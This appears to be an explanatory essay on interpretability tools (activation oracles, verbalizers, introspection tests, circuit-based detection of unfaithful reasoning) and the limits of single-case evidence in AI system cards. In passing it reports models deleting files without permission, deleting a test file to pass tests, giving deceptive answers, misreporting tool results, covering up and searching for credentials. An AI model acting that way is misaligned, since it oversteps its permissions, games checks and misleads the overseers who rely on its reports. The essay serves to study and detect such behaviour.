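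Most of the steering experiments in both system cards concern groups of transcripts. For example, Anthropic collected coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut each one off just before the act. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive acts more common, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more. This is evidence about what tends to make such acts more likely, but any particular deletion may have had another cause.

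### Readers that turn activations into text

The text-producing tool in these cases is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to answer questions about those activations. For instance, a researcher can give the oracle activations from a model that is keeping a secret and ask what the secret is.

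The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder text tokens, and the researchers add one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the recorded activation but not its size. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

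- questions about the instructions that a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 text tokens that came before or after the recorded activations

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that they had not used in training. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal evidence. In another, they trained models on facts about fictional people and then recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is unclear how much of this information the activations contained,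 so a perfect oracle might not have scored 100%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly, and that the oracles answer even when their confidence is low because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

An oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that text, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains. The test with fictional people guards against this because the facts weren't in the prompt, but most case reports have no such safeguard. After Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "491", the oracle described the model as giving a deceptive response. A person who read the transcript and saw the tool's result would say the same, so the oracle's description may add little to the transcript.

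For its system cards, Anthropic trained models that describe an activation freely instead of answering a question about it. It first called them activation oracles and later activation verbalizers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) pairs a verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor, which has to recover the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *natural language autoencoders*, the researchers collect activations by running a large amount of text through the target model, then train the pair together to make the recovered activations similar to the originals.

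This pushes the verbalizer to include information that is really in the activation, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may still invent some details. The investigators treat a concept as well supported if it comes up repeatedly, especially at several positions in the text. That rules out isolated inventions, but a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake at many positions. In the case of the deleted test file, the descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of text tokens, although the model never wrote about one. The task instructions had said that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so a verbalizer that recovered this context could mention grading whether or not grading affected the decision. Anthropic says that it did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the outputs.

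Two methods can also disagree about the same concept. To find out when Claude Mythos Preview represented a conversation as a test, Anthropic used both a verbalizer and a probe built from contrasting prompts. Their results were only weakly correlated.

A reader network can describe a single activation, but it does so using a general mapping from patterns to descriptions, learned from a great many activations. Its description of a new pattern is reliable only if that pattern means what similar patterns meant in training. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained contain more of a general map of the model's behaviour than a feature dictionary does. They were trained partly to predict the text that follows an activation, so they learn which internal states usually precede which outputs. Explaining one output with such an oracle therefore still relies on a general map, which is stored in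 a second network.

Even a correct description of an internal state doesn't show that the state affected the output. In principle, a researcher could use a reconstructor to help test this by changing one word of the description, converting the edited description back into an activation, and inserting that activation into the original run.

### Whether a model can report its own states

Asking the model what led to its answer is an alternative to training a reader, but the model can base a plausible account on the conversation and on how people usually explain themselves, without using any information about the internal state in question.

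In concept-injection experiments, researchers add a direction for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The prompt contains no clue about the concept, so if the model names the concept only when it is injected, the report depends causally on the injected state. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found in 2025 that language models can sometimes tell when researchers are steering them and describe the concept.

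This would be a difference claim about a report, but it needs a further check, because adding a direction for "tree" may just make the word "tree" more likely, whatever the question. The evidence is stronger if the model first reports that something unusual is present, or if it gives the right answer in a form that the injection doesn't directly promote. The model succeeds only sometimes, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to rely on one particular report. A strong artificial signal may also be easier to detect than the states that ordinarily lead to an answer.

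Researchers have also trained models to explain their own computation, including what happens when someone patches an activation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Li and others that such a model explains its own internal workings better than a different model does. This suggests that models can have some privileged access to their own workings, though these models had been trained for this. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos Preview probably doesn't have reliable introspective access.

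### Comparing circuits with written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. The reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect this in single answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by comparing each sentence with a circuit. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

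1. In each sentence, select a few text tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what the model predicted next.
2. Build a small attribution graph from those text tokens, and use a neural network to compress it into a list of numbers.
3. Represent the written sentence by the model's average activations at one middle layer.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one based on the circuits and one on the written sentences, and measure the distance between them.

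The method treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On four sets of questions about logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology, it classified between 69% and 78% of answers correctly. A language model that judged only the written text scored between 53% and 74%. By selecting text tokens, Shen and colleagues also reduced the number they had to trace by more than 60%. An earlier method that traced every text token ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

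The distance is less direct evidence than it sounds, because Shen and colleagues trained it to match labels. For reasoning that people had labelled faithful, the training penalty is the distance s itself. For reasoning labelled unfaithful, it is

max(0, m − s)

where m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, an unfaithful example at a distance of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.7, and training pushes the distance up. The method therefore learns which patterns go with human judgements of unfaithfulness. The people who made those judgements applied set criteria to the reasoning, such as whether it merely justified an answer already chosen, and had no record of the actual cause to check against.

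The "written" side of the comparison also consists of activations, so the method compares two descriptions of the model's internal state rather than a circuit with a text. Detectors trained on one subject often worked well on another, but when either subject was mathematics, they mostly scored less than half as high as usual on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

CIE-Scorer can flag a single explanation as suspicious, but it relies on a general mapping and doesn't identify what produced the answer instead. Shen and colleagues changed words in the reasoning to select text tokens, but did not check the verdicts by changing internal states.

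### The limits of a single case

Medical case reports on unusual patients are useful for showing that something can happen, and the system cards do the same for models. They show, for instance, that a model can misreport a tool's result without any sign of prior deception, and they suggest states worth testing.

How investigators find cases affects what the cases can show. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled transcripts from training and kept those where a feature for something like deception or unsafe behaviour was more active than in 99% of a reference set. It then removed groups of transcripts in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand. Anthropic published a few examples out of many.

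Choosing transcripts in which a feature is active and misconduct occurs is a sensible way to find problems, but it guarantees that the feature's label will match the behaviour. Suppose there are 100,000 transcripts, a "manipulation" feature is unusually active in 1% of them, and 0.5% contain serious misconduct. Even if the feature and the misconduct are unrelated, about five transcripts will have both (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.005). Someone who reads only those five will see the manipulation feature active during misconduct every time.

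To judge whether the match between a feature and misbehaviour means anything, one also needs transcripts where the feature was active and nothing went wrong, and transcripts where the model misbehaved without it. Such comparisons are sometimes available. In Claude Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but Anthropic also found it active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. Anthropic also found signs of awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns in artificial test conversations, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. Most of the single episodes have no such comparison.

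Intervening on the episode itself largely removes the need for a separate comparison. Investigators can change a state, rerun the model from the same point and compare the result with the unchanged run, so it doesn't matter that they chose the case because it was striking. This is why the search for credentials is better evidence of a cause than the cover-ups, even though the features in the cover-ups have more alarming names. Outsiders can't run the missing interventions because they don't have these models' weights.

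An intervention on one case wouldn't show that other cases have the same cause. After studying Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic linked answer thrashing to problems whose answers in the training data were wrong. Anthropic then found the same behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview with other material, such as variable names in code, and now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it. The explanation of the "48" may still be correct.
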